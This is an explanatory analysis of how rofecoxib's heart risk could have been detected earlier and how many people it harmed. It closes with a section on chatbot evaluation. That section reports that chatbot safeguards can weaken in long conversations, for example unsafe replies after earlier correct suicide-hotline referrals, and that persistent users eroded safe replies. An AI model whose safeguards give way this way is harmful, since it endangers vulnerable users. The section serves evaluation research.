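For every 1,000 people who took diclofenac or a COX-2 inhibitor for a year, about three more had a vascular event than among 1,000 people on placebo, and one of the three died. By the power formula, a single trial would need about 28,000 patient-years to detect a relative risk of 1.41 if its placebo group had events at the same rate as APPROVe's. APPROVe had less than a quarter of that many patient-years.

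These results change the meaning of Merck's most reassuring evidence in 1999, the comparison with older NSAIDs. If ibuprofen and diclofenac raise the risk about as much as rofecoxib does, that comparison would have shown no difference no matter how many patients Merck enrolled.

The results also weaken Merck's explanation of VIGOR. If the fivefold difference was accurate, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for it. The pooled estimate for coronary events is a reduction of 16%, and even the favourable end of the interval is only 48%.

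However, the collaboration's data came mostly from short trials. Participants in the placebo trials contributed less than seven months of data each on average. The collaboration found only limited evidence of added vascular risk in the first six months and no sign that the relative risk grew with longer treatment. But it cautioned that the trials were too short to reliably show the effects of prolonged use.

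In a 2006 review, European regulators saw signs that diclofenac's risk was similar to that of COX-2 inhibitors, but they could not draw firm conclusions and called for an independent study. In June 2013, after the pooled analysis, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended the same heart precautions for diclofenac as for COX-2 inhibitors. EMA's *PRAC recommends the same cardiovascular precautions for diclofenac* estimates that the drug raises the number of heart attacks among people at moderate risk from 8 to 11 per 1,000 a year. Eight of every 11 heart attacks among these users would have happened anyway, which helps explain why doctors did not notice the extra three.

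McGettigan and Henry (2013), in *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk*, found that diclofenac was still the most widely used NSAID across 15 countries in 2011, and that 74 countries had it on their lists of essential medicines. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports that Japan's health ministry revised its precautions for NSAIDs in October 2024, 50 years after diclofenac's launch in Japan, because a national database study had linked NSAIDs to heart attacks and strokes.

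A 2026 viewpoint article, *In Patients Experiencing Pain and Inflammation, the Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, argues that taking an NSAID is more likely a marker of heart risk than its cause, because the conditions that lead people to take painkillers also raise that risk. This is a serious objection to studies of ordinary prescribing, and it may explain some of the small increases they have found for NSAIDs other than diclofenac and rofecoxib. It is much less convincing for those two drugs, because trials in which chance decided who took which drug found similar increases. In studies of ordinary prescribing, McGettigan and Henry give relative risks of 1.40 for diclofenac and 1.45 for rofecoxib, while the pooled trials gave 1.41 and 1.38.

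## Could the harm have been found earlier?

By the end of 2000, trials had given good reason to suspect that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. By April 2001 Merck also knew that more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo in its Alzheimer's trials. Medical records could have strengthened the suspicion at about the same time. But none of this evidence was as convincing as a large placebo-controlled trial would have been.

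### Adding up the arthritis trials

In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), published five weeks after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined 18 Merck-sponsored trials that had compared rofecoxib with placebo or another NSAID in 25,273 people with arthritis or back pain. They added each trial in the year its heart data first became available, whether to the FDA, at a conference or in a journal. This method, called cumulative meta-analysis, shows what someone keeping a running total would have seen each year.

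Jüni and colleagues pooled the rofecoxib trials cumulatively. Before VIGOR was included, the trials had recorded 16 heart attacks and showed no sign of a difference in risk between rofecoxib and the comparison groups. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. By the end of 2000, the total was 52 among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). They found little evidence that the risk depended on the comparison drug (P = 0.41) or the length of the trial (P = 0.82), and concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

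| Trials | Relative risk of a heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Against placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| Against NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Against naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |
| Shorter than six months | 2.33 (0.90 to 6.03) |
| Six months or longer | 2.17 (1.03 to 4.59) |

The P value of 0.41 is weak support for pooling all the comparisons. Judging by the widths of these intervals, if naproxen really halved the risk of a heart attack, the difference between the placebo trials and the naproxen trials would have been statistically significant only about one time in six. Without the naproxen trials, the relative risk is roughly 1.3 (interval 0.6 to 2.7). Carné and Cruz made a similar objection in 2005 in *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*, saying that most of the evidence still came from VIGOR and that the analysis had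 not ruled out a protective effect of naproxen.

Jüni and colleagues had a better argument against that explanation. They also combined 11 studies of ordinary prescribing and found that people on naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk of a heart attack (0.75 to 0.99). Even at the low end of VIGOR's confidence interval, rofecoxib carried 1.68 times the risk of naproxen. Multiplying the two figures shows that rofecoxib would still have raised the risk by 44%. Merck replied that the protective effect was clearest in people with rheumatoid arthritis, who were the most likely to take full doses of naproxen consistently, as VIGOR's patients did. That is reasonable, but Jüni and colleagues noted that studies funded by Merck tended to find a larger protective effect than the others.

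However, ten of the 11 naproxen studies came out in 2002 or later. At the end of 2000, someone keeping a running total would have seen the doubled risk but lacked the best evidence that rofecoxib caused it.

### The comparison with placebo

Merck kept its own running total of cardiovascular events in rofecoxib trials, published in *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001). In September 2000 the total covered more than 28,000 patients. According to Merck's 2005 briefing, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, it showed no discernible difference between rofecoxib and placebo, or between rofecoxib and NSAIDs other than naproxen. Merck drew the same conclusion from the final update, which covered more than 32,000 patients and included data up to June 2003.

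Merck kept the naproxen trials separate, while Jüni and colleagues pooled them with the rest. Merck also combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes into one outcome. It did so because specialists had not checked the events in the older trials, and when they did check events of these kinds, they usually confirmed them. But combining outcomes can hide a harm that affects only one of them. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues collected, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes and 1.55 for a similar combined outcome. Jüni and colleagues had an advantage in choosing heart attacks as their main outcome, because VIGOR had already shown that the difference was in heart attacks.

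Merck also included the two Alzheimer's trials, which Jüni and colleagues left out because they studied only people with arthritis or back pain. Including them favoured the drug. Adding the heart attacks in those trials up to September 2000 to Jüni's placebo comparison gives a relative risk of about 0.9, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. This is evidence against a doubling of risk, but not against a 50% increase.

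Joseph Ross and colleagues reached a different answer in 2009. They pooled data on 20,152 participants from all 30 placebo-controlled trials that Merck had conducted before September 2004 (Medical Xpress, 2009). They counted deaths from any cause as well as thrombotic events.

| Data available by | Relative risk of a thrombotic event or death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
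| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

Merck's chief executive told the US Senate in November 2004 that pooled trials showed no difference from placebo. After Ross and colleagues published their analysis, a Merck spokesman said that it "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* Ross and colleagues had all been consultants to people suing the company. They obtained their data through the lawsuits, which gave them access to six trials that Merck had never published.

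The figures for 2000 and 2001 are weaker evidence than they look. The first estimate fell sharply within six months, as estimates based on few events often do. Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test accumulating data four times at equal intervals, a harmless drug has about a 13% chance of showing a significant difference at least once, compared with 5% for a single test. By April 2002 the increase was harder to dismiss, but it was much smaller than the fivefold difference in VIGOR and partly reflected deaths that may have been unrelated to clots.

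### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Those deaths were themselves a warning. One of the Alzheimer's trials enrolled 1,457 older people with mild memory problems to test whether 25 mg of rofecoxib could delay the disease. The other enrolled 692 people who probably or possibly already had it. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (2008), Psaty and Kronmal compared Merck's internal analyses with what the company told the FDA. Kronmal had seen the documents while working for a lawyer suing Merck.

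| Deaths from any cause | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.1) |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 | 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33) |

The interval in the middle row comes from the approximate formula for uncommon events. If the drug had no effect on the risk of death, a split of deaths as uneven as 34 to 12 would happen about once in 600 trials.

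The first two rows differ because Merck used different counting rules. Its internal analysis included deaths among patients who had stopped taking the tablets. For the larger trial, the report to the FDA apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after the last dose. For the smaller trial, the report added deaths in the three months after the trial. It concluded that the deaths did not indicate a specific risk from rofecoxib.

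The FDA was still worried, and in December 2001 it asked Merck whether the larger trial's safety board and ethics committees knew of the excess deaths and had discussed the ethics of continuing. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics committees, and the trial had no safety board. The trial went on for about two more years, during which another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck did not send the FDA the fuller counts until 2003.

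It is less clear that these people died of clots. In the final data, thrombotic events were about equally common on rofecoxib and placebo, with a relative risk of 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53), and Merck argued that no particular kind of death stood out. Kronmal's analysis does show 21 deaths from heart disease on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo. But there were also 24 deaths from causes other than heart disease and cancer on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, which clotting does not readily explain. Psaty and Kronmal thought that a safety board would have stopped the trial early. That seems likely, because a board can act on a threefold difference in deaths without knowing the cause.

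The Alzheimer's trials contained another clue. The final data, from June 2003, showed fewer thrombotic events on rofecoxib than on placebo for the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck looked for the same pattern in its pooled trials, did not find it, and attributed the Alzheimer's result to chance. That was a reasonable explanation for one odd result, but most of the other trials were too short to test for the pattern. Fifteen months later, the event curves for rofecoxib and placebo in APPROVe also separated at about 18 months.

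### Searching medical records

Medical records include heart attacks that nobody has blamed on a drug, so they avoid the main weakness of spontaneous reports. In March 2026 Moslemzadeh and colleagues published a study of how soon British family doctors' records could have revealed the harm. They identified 3,218 people, with an average age of 74, who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting rofecoxib, and analysed the data in two ways.

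Moslemzadeh and colleagues ran a nested case–control study within a group of people who had all been prescribed rofecoxib. They matched each person who had an event (a case) with up to four others in the group who had not had one by that date (controls) and who were of the same sex, of similar age and from the same practice. If rofecoxib raises the risk while people are taking it, the ratio of current to past users should be higher among cases than among controls. The ratio was 0.88 among cases (1,350 current and 1,533 past users) and 0.73 among controls (4,025 and 5,532), so it was 1.21 times as high among cases. After allowing for the matching and for differences such as smoking, the estimate was 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29).

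A case-crossover study needs only the cases, because it compares each person with themselves at an earlier time. The researchers looked at the three months before each event and at up to four earlier three-month periods. People were on rofecoxib in 42% of the final periods and 29% of the earlier ones, which gave a relative risk of 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18). This method removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as sex or genes.

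Moslemzadeh and colleagues then repeated both analyses using only the first one, two, three or four years of data. The case-crossover method gave a significant result after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). The case-control method took three years, with an estimate of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). Its estimate after two years was almost the same, at 1.48, but the interval was wider and included 1 (0.95 to 2.32).

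The study also gives evidence about when the risk begins. The relative risk was 1.05 (0.91 to 1.20) for people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for up to a month, 1.12 (0.96 to 1.30) for one to three months, 1.28 (1.08 to 1.52) for three to six months, and 1.25 (1.11 to 1.42) for longer use. Risk did not clearly rise in the first three months, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a three-month delay. An 18-month delay fits these results poorly, although they include heart failure, which APPROVe linked to rofecoxib well before month 18.

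Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Danish health registers that reported similar detection times, *Sequential Epidemiological Analyses of Real-World Data* by Abbasi and colleagues. The study found that a method related to the case-crossover method could have linked rofecoxib to heart attacks after 1.5 years. A cohort study, which follows users and non-users forward in time, would have taken 3.5 years.

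Patadia and colleagues searched seven databases covering about 30 million people in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. By the third quarter of 2000, people on rofecoxib had 4.5 times the heart attack risk of people not taking it (2.84 to 6.72). The estimate later settled at about twice the risk. Patadia and colleagues caution that researchers at the time would have waited another six to twelve months for the data.

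None of these signals would have come before VIGOR's first results. They would have helped explain those results, though, because the comparisons did not depend on naproxen.

### Rising sales and small effects

The case-crossover result after two years has a serious weakness. When a drug is new, more people take it each month, so people are more likely to be on it just before a heart attack than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. Suppose 40% of cases take a harmless drug in the three months before their heart attack and 20% took it in earlier periods. The method would give a relative risk of (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8), or about 2.7.

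Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that falling use after the 2002 label change could have had the opposite effect. Their selection of patients probably made the early bias worse. Everyone in the study had started rofecoxib before their event, but the comparison periods could go back to the drug's launch, so many of those periods probably came before the person's first prescription. The estimate fell from 3.94 after two years to 1.83 over the whole period, as one would expect if rising use had inflated the early figure.

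The Danish researchers used a case-time-control design, which corrects for much of this. It makes the same comparison over time in people who have not had a heart attack, then divides the ratio for the heart attack patients by the ratio for these controls. In the example, both ratios would be 2.7, so the result would be 1. The Danish figure of 1.5 years is therefore more credible than the British figure of two, provided that use was rising at the same pace in both groups.

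The case–control method avoids this bias by comparing people on the same date, but other differences between people could explain a result as small as the one it gave. Suppose that half of current users and 27% of past users have arthritis so painful that they hardly move, and that this doubles their risk of a heart attack. A harmless drug would then appear to raise the risk by a factor of 1.5/1.27, or 1.18, which is what the British study found. The researchers adjusted for many conditions, but family doctors' records do not include everything that makes someone stay on a painkiller. The case-crossover method can also be biased, because a flare-up of arthritis could lead someone to take rofecoxib and also raise their risk for a few weeks.

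The European search did not correct for such differences, and it counted a relative risk of 2 or more as a signal. McGettigan and Henry later estimated a relative risk of 1.45 from studies of ordinary prescribing, which would have been too low to count. The signal in 2000 may therefore have depended partly on bias that made the drug look more dangerous than it was.

Some researchers studied prescribing records while Vioxx was on sale. Merck's briefing describes one study that found a significantly higher risk only above 25 mg, and another that found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with celecoxib, but only in the first 90 days. Two others found no difference from people taking no NSAID. Merck gave more weight to its trials, arguing that doctors tended to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors to sicker patients. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*,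 describes observational evidence of early and late risk but says that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials was lacking.

Merck also pointed out that studies of patient records had not found the heart risk that later appeared in a trial of celecoxib. That is a good reason to distrust such studies, but it applies equally to the ones that found nothing wrong with rofecoxib.

### Hindsight and false alarms

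The researchers in all the later studies already knew which drug to examine and which illness to look for. A regulator searching records in 2000 without knowing this would have had to test thousands of combinations. Suppose it tests 5,000 pairs of drugs and illnesses, 100 of which are real harms. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 2.5% chance of flagging a harmless pair, there will be about 80 true alarms and 120 false ones. Bias and repeated testing would add more false alarms. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, an earlier study that linked rofecoxib to heart attacks across a population, warns of this problem when monitoring many drugs at once.

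If the regulator set a stricter threshold, so that a harmless pair set off an alarm only once in 2,000 tests, it would get two or three false alarms. But detecting a doubled risk would take longer, because by the power formula it would require about 142 events instead of 65. A stricter threshold also wouldn't correct for bias. In a large enough database, a 20% increase in risk that comes only from bias will pass almost any statistical test.

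This is a strong objection to the idea that automatic screening alone would have exposed rofecoxib's risk, but a much weaker one to the claim that somebody should have checked this particular drug. Before the drug was approved, researchers had proposed a way it could cause clots, and in March 2000 the VIGOR trial showed a large difference in heart attacks. From then on, nobody needed hindsight to know that the drug's effect on the heart should be checked. The FDA did not launch Sentinel, its system for monitoring health records, until 2008.

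Carné and Cruz called it "unfair" to judge the decision by pooling trials after the withdrawal. They argued that regulators weigh many kinds of evidence, and that pooling trials to look for stomach bleeding would have removed several older NSAIDs years before. That is a fair defence of individual officials, but it does not explain why nobody outside Merck was keeping a running total of the trial results when the FDA already had most of the data.

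### A trial that could have settled it

Merck's reasons for withdrawing the drug in 2004 were unanswered safety questions and the availability of other treatments. Jüni and colleagues pointed out that both reasons had applied for years. At the end of 2000, though, the evidence justified a prominent warning and an urgent trial but did not clearly require a withdrawal, since the direct comparisons with placebo showed no excess of heart attacks. By mid-2001 the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials had made the case for the warning and the trial much stronger, but only Merck had the full figures.

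Merck planned to study heart risk by combining APPROVe, VICTOR and a trial of prostate cancer prevention in more than 15,000 men, for a total of over 25,000 people. It had also considered comparing rofecoxib with another NSAID in arthritis patients, or running a trial in people with acute heart disease, but chose neither. Merck completed the plan in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR's first results, and the prostate trial did not start until 2003. The board that was to monitor heart risk across all three trials never met.

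A faster trial was possible in principle. VIGOR had enrolled 8,076 patients in about six months and finished within 15 months of its start. A placebo-controlled trial of that size, started in the second half of 2000 in people who did not need a painkiller, could have finished by early 2002. Recruitment might have taken longer, since APPROVe took 21 months to enrol 2,586 people. With about 5,600 patient-years, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a doubling of risk if the increase was present from the start. It would probably have missed a 50% increase, and it could not have detected a harm that began only after 18 months.

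## How many people were harmed?

In the United States, rofecoxib probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and sudden deaths from heart disease. The best-known estimate is 88,000 to 140,000 cases. Nobody counted the victims, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. Every published total comes from a multiplication:

excess cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1).

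Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, the background rate is 8 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, and the relative risk is 2. Without the drug, 8,000 of them would have a heart attack, and the drug adds 8,000 more. If the relative risk is 1.5, the drug adds 4,000. For rofecoxib, researchers had only rough values for the number of users, the background rate and the relative risk.

### The Californian study

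After VIGOR, David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues measured the risk in ordinary patients. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation with more than 6 million members in California, and published the results in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005).

The researchers identified about 1.4 million adults who had filled a prescription for an NSAID between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 were hospitalized for a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched these cases with 31,496 controls of the same age and sex from the same part of the state, and compared which drugs the two groups were taking.

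| Rofecoxib dose | Cases taking it | Controls taking it | Relative risk against celecoxib (95% interval) | Relative risk against past NSAID use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| More than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) |
| Any dose | 68 | 196 | 1.59 (1.10 to 2.32) | 1.34 (0.98 to 1.82) |

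Although the database was large, the high-dose result depends on only 18 people. The comparison with celecoxib gives higher figures because people on celecoxib had slightly fewer heart attacks than past NSAID users, perhaps by chance. The records lacked data on smoking and low-dose aspirin use, but a telephone survey of 817 controls found no clear differences in either between users of different NSAIDs. One of the researchers had consulted for Pfizer, the maker of celecoxib, and for lawyers suing over rofecoxib.

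### How 106.7 million prescriptions became 88,000 to 140,000 cases

Graham and colleagues calculated the famous range using relative risks from Merck's own trials rather than the Californian ones. They used 5 for high doses, from VIGOR, and 2 for standard doses, from APPROVe. American pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. For the background rate of heart attacks, the researchers used 7.9 per 1,000 patient-years, from a trial of celecoxib, and 12.4, from a study of TennCare, Tennessee's health programme for people on low incomes.

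Weighted by each dose's share of prescriptions, the average added relative risk is 0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1, or about 1.5. Working backwards from the published totals then gives about 7.3 million patient-years of use, or 25 days per prescription. High doses made up less than a fifth of prescriptions but account for nearly half of the estimated excess. That part of the estimate depends on VIGOR's very imprecise comparison with naproxen.

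Graham had published a much lower estimate a few months earlier. In a memo dated 30 September 2004, he put the excess at 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 1999 to 2003, compared with the number expected if patients had taken celecoxib instead. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), a news digest that a doctors' campaign group reposted, gives the number and says it was based on 92.8 million prescriptions. Extracts from the memo in *Drug Recalls* confirm the relative risks, 3.7 at high doses and 1.5 at standard doses. The high-dose figure later fell to 3.58 after the researchers removed people who did not meet the study's entry rules.

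Graham (2004) gave the Senate both estimates in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. He called the earlier one, "nearly 28,000", extremely conservative and offered 88,000 to 139,000 as more realistic. The journal article rounded the upper figure to 140,000.

The lower end of the new range is more than three times the old estimate. The additional prescriptions raise the total by 15%. If the share of high doses was the same, replacing the Californian relative risks with those from Merck's trials multiplies it by about 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.6 must come from a higher background rate or more days per prescription.

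### Cases and deaths

All these totals include both people who survived a heart attack and people who died. ConsumerAffairs ran the headline *FDA Estimates Vioxx Caused 27,785 Deaths*, but the article correctly described the figure as heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths.

Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of the 88,000 to 139,000 people harmed had probably died. The often-quoted figure of 55,000 deaths, which appears in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, comes from taking 40% of the top estimate. The journal article used a national estimate that 44% of such cases are fatal, and Abraham (2005), in *Study finds Vioxx took deadly toll*, used that rate to calculate 39,000 to 61,000 deaths. Only 27% of the cases in the Californian study itself were fatal, which would give 24,000 to 38,000 deaths.

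Graham also compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. The comparison treats each case as a passenger, although nearly everyone on a crashing airliner dies and not every case was fatal. In his written testimony, Graham asked senators to ignore this difference, but he left that caveat out when he spoke, according to the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

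At the same hearing, Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. She was right that nobody could identify the people the drug had killed. But she also said that death rates in the VIGOR trial were equal. In fact, 22 patients died on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the drug caused no deaths.

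### How far the American total can move

The next table keeps the 7.3 million patient-years and the 17.6% share of high doses but changes the other assumptions. The lowest background rate comes from the whole Californian group, which had 8,143 cases in 2.3 million patient-years. It is probably too low for rofecoxib users, who tended to be older than people on ibuprofen, the most common drug in that group. The last column uses the relative risks that McGettigan and Henry calculated from studies of ordinary prescribing, 2.17 at high doses and 1.37 at standard doses.

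| Background rate per 1,000 patient-years | Relative risks from Merck's trials | Californian relative risks (against celecoxib) | Relative risks from pooled prescribing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Californian study) | 39,000 | 22,000 | 13,000 |
| 7.9 (celecoxib trial) | 88,000 | 49,000 | 29,000 |
| 12.4 (TennCare) | 138,000 | 76,000 | 46,000 |

The smallest of the nine totals is 13,000, and only one is above 100,000. That one combines the highest relative risks with the background rate of a poor and unusually ill population. The totals can also be checked against the pooled placebo trials of COX-2 inhibitors, which found three additional vascular events per 1,000 patient-years. Over 7.3 million patient-years, that rate gives 22,000 additional events, including about 7,000 deaths.

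Topol told HealthDay that the 88,000 to 140,000 range was reasonable and "still conservative". He had already published an estimate of up to 160,000, but that figure included strokes. Graham told the Senate that Topol had used a method similar to his own, so their agreement adds little independent support for the range.

### Was it 1.3 million worldwide?

Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a far larger number, a potential 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They take the difference found in APPROVe, 16 more events per 1,000 patients on rofecoxib than on placebo, and multiply it by the 80 million people who took the drug.

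The 16 events occurred over up to three years of treatment. Patients given rofecoxib in APPROVe took it for an average of 2.4 years (patient-years divided by number of patients). The calculation therefore assumes that all 80 million people took the drug for as long as the trial's patients did, including those who took it for a sprained ankle.

American use was much shorter, averaging 4.4 months per person (7.3 million patient-years across about 20 million people). The table applies different average durations of use to 80 million people and takes APPROVe's placebo rate of 7.8 events per 1,000 patient-years as the background rate. The relative risk of 1.43 comes from Ross and colleagues' pooled analysis of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, and the 1.18 comes from the British family doctors' records.

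| Average time on rofecoxib | Relative risk 1.92 (APPROVe) | Relative risk 1.43 (pooled trials) | Relative risk 1.18 (British records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 1,380,000 | 640,000 | 270,000 |
| 1 year | 570,000 | 270,000 | 110,000 |
| 4.4 months | 210,000 | 98,000 | 41,000 |
| 2 months | 96,000 | 45,000 | 19,000 |

The top left figure is slightly above 1.3 million because patients on placebo stayed in APPROVe longer, which the count per 1,000 patients does not adjust for. At the American average of 4.4 months of use, the total is 41,000 to 210,000. These figures are crude, since the three relative risks cover somewhat different illnesses and nobody knows whether people elsewhere used the drug for as long as Americans did. Many users also had a higher background rate than APPROVe's patients, and doubling that rate would double every number in the table. But the 1.3 million estimate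 is credible only if typical users took the drug for several times longer than the American figures suggest or were at several times the risk.

### Objections from Merck and others

Merck rejected the estimates without offering one of its own. According to PNHP, Merck spokesman Chris Loder said there was no reliable way to estimate the number of events because there was no reliable way to measure how much Vioxx people had taken. He added that a heart attack in someone taking Vioxx did not show that Vioxx had caused it. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, called the published estimates "just speculation" when the committee's chairman asked him for the company's figure.

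Loder's first point is a good reason to give a wide range. His second is true of individual patients but doesn't prevent anyone from estimating a total.

Gilmartin also told the senators that the risk began only after 18 months of continuous use. If so, the formula would include far fewer patient-years, because most people took the drug for much less time. If 5% of the 20 million American users passed 18 months and then continued for another year on average, there would be a million patient-years at risk. With a background rate of 7.9 per 1,000 and the relative risk of 4.45 that APPROVe found after month 18, there would still be about 27,000 additional cases.

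Muhammad Mamdani, a Canadian researcher who had studied the same drugs, told Abraham that the totals looked like "back-of-the envelope calculations" and that the truth could be higher or lower. That criticism is fair, but his claim that most of the heart problems in the Californian study involved high doses is less convincing. The relative risk was higher at those doses, but 58 of the 68 patients on rofecoxib who had an event were taking 25 mg or less. Based on the comparison with celecoxib, rofecoxib would account for about 19 of those 58 cases and 7 of the 10 at high doses.

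Mamdani also argued that so large an effect would have caused a visible spike in heart attacks, and that Canadian researchers had seen none. But even the higher American range amounts to 16,000 to 26,000 cases a year, at a time when the United States had more than a million heart attacks and coronary deaths a year. An increase of about 2%, spread over several years as sales grew, would be hard to see in national figures.

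A weakness of the 27,785 estimate is that it relies on one Californian health plan. The higher range does not have this weakness, but it applies relative risks from trials that left out many people with heart disease to background rates from groups in which heart attacks were far more common. The total is right only if rofecoxib multiplied the risk by the same factor in the trial participants and in those groups.

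### The $4.85 billion settlement

In November 2007 Merck agreed, without admitting fault, to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits brought by people who had a heart attack or stroke after taking Vioxx.

The settlement cannot be used to estimate how many people the drug harmed. On the lower of Graham's two sets of assumptions, about 146,000 Americans had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease while taking rofecoxib, and 58,000 of them would have done so without it. Those 58,000 could sue, as could the people the drug had harmed, and neither they nor Merck could tell who belonged to which group. Many others never made a claim. The amount also reflects what Merck expected to spend on lawyers and what it might have lost at trial, so dividing it by an average payment would give a number of claims, not injuries.

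### Heart attacks caused and bleeding prevented

A full account of the drug's effects has to include the stomach bleeds it prevented. Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that, per 1,000 patient-years in VIGOR, patients on rofecoxib had 24 fewer stomach events (about eight of them serious) and six more heart attacks than patients on naproxen.

Over 7.3 million patient-years, those rates would mean about 58,000 fewer serious stomach events and 44,000 more heart attacks. Psaty said about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, which gives 11,000 deaths. The Stanford researcher Gurkirpal Singh told the committee that bleeding from NSAIDs led to over 103,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year in the United States, or about 16 deaths per 100 admissions. At that rate, rofecoxib would have prevented roughly 9,000 deaths, nearly as many as it caused. However, Psaty said stomach events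 are usually not fatal and most patients recover completely, while heart attack survivors often have lasting damage.

VIGOR's patients were also at low risk of heart attacks. Psaty cited a study of ordinary practice in which people on naproxen had about eight times the heart attack rate of similar patients in VIGOR. If rofecoxib raised their risk by the same proportion as in VIGOR, it would cause 48 additional heart attacks per 1,000 such patients a year, twice the number of stomach events it prevented in the trial. Older and sicker patients also bleed more, so the drug would prevent more stomach events among them, but Psaty thought the additional heart attacks could conceivably outnumber the stomach events prevented.

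The balance also depends on what people would have taken instead. Judging by the pooled trials, rofecoxib may have been better than high-dose ibuprofen, which is harder on the stomach, and about as good as diclofenac, but worse for both the heart and the stomach than taking no NSAID.

If rofecoxib had been withdrawn earlier, most people with arthritis would have taken another painkiller. In 2005 FDA officials concluded that large, long trials did not clearly show a greater heart risk with COX-2 inhibitors than with older NSAIDs. If that was true of rofecoxib at ordinary doses, earlier withdrawal would have prevented fewer heart attacks than the totals suggest, because many patients would have switched to drugs with a similar risk. The benefit would have been largest for people taking 50 mg and for those who could have managed on naproxen or without any NSAID.

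## Which harms of AI systems have short tests missed?

Companies and researchers often test chatbots with single questions or brief conversations. These tests have missed failures that appear later in a conversation. They also can't measure how weeks of use affect a person, or how often a rare problem occurs among hundreds of millions of users. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier or mentally ill is much weaker than the evidence that chatbots fail in long conversations. Short tests seem to have exaggerated the danger of political persuasion by chatbots.

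### Failures later in a conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

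A model can fail late in a conversation even if its safeguards have not weakened. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, however long the conversation has lasted. A test of one reply will usually miss the problem, but a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40% chance of including at least one unsafe reply. Similarly, a short trial can miss a drug's harm even if the risk is present from the first day. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers have to find that the failure rate per reply rises as the conversation goes on.

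*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used real conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply met the study's requirements but a later one did not. A test of first replies would have missed all of these failures, but they could have occurred even if the failure rate stayed constant throughout a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has better evidence of a rising rate. It scored replies throughout each conversation and found that the share of safe ones fell as users kept pursuing a harmful goal. It attributes the decline to this persistence and not simply to the number of messages, so the result may not apply to long conversations about harmless topics such as cooking.

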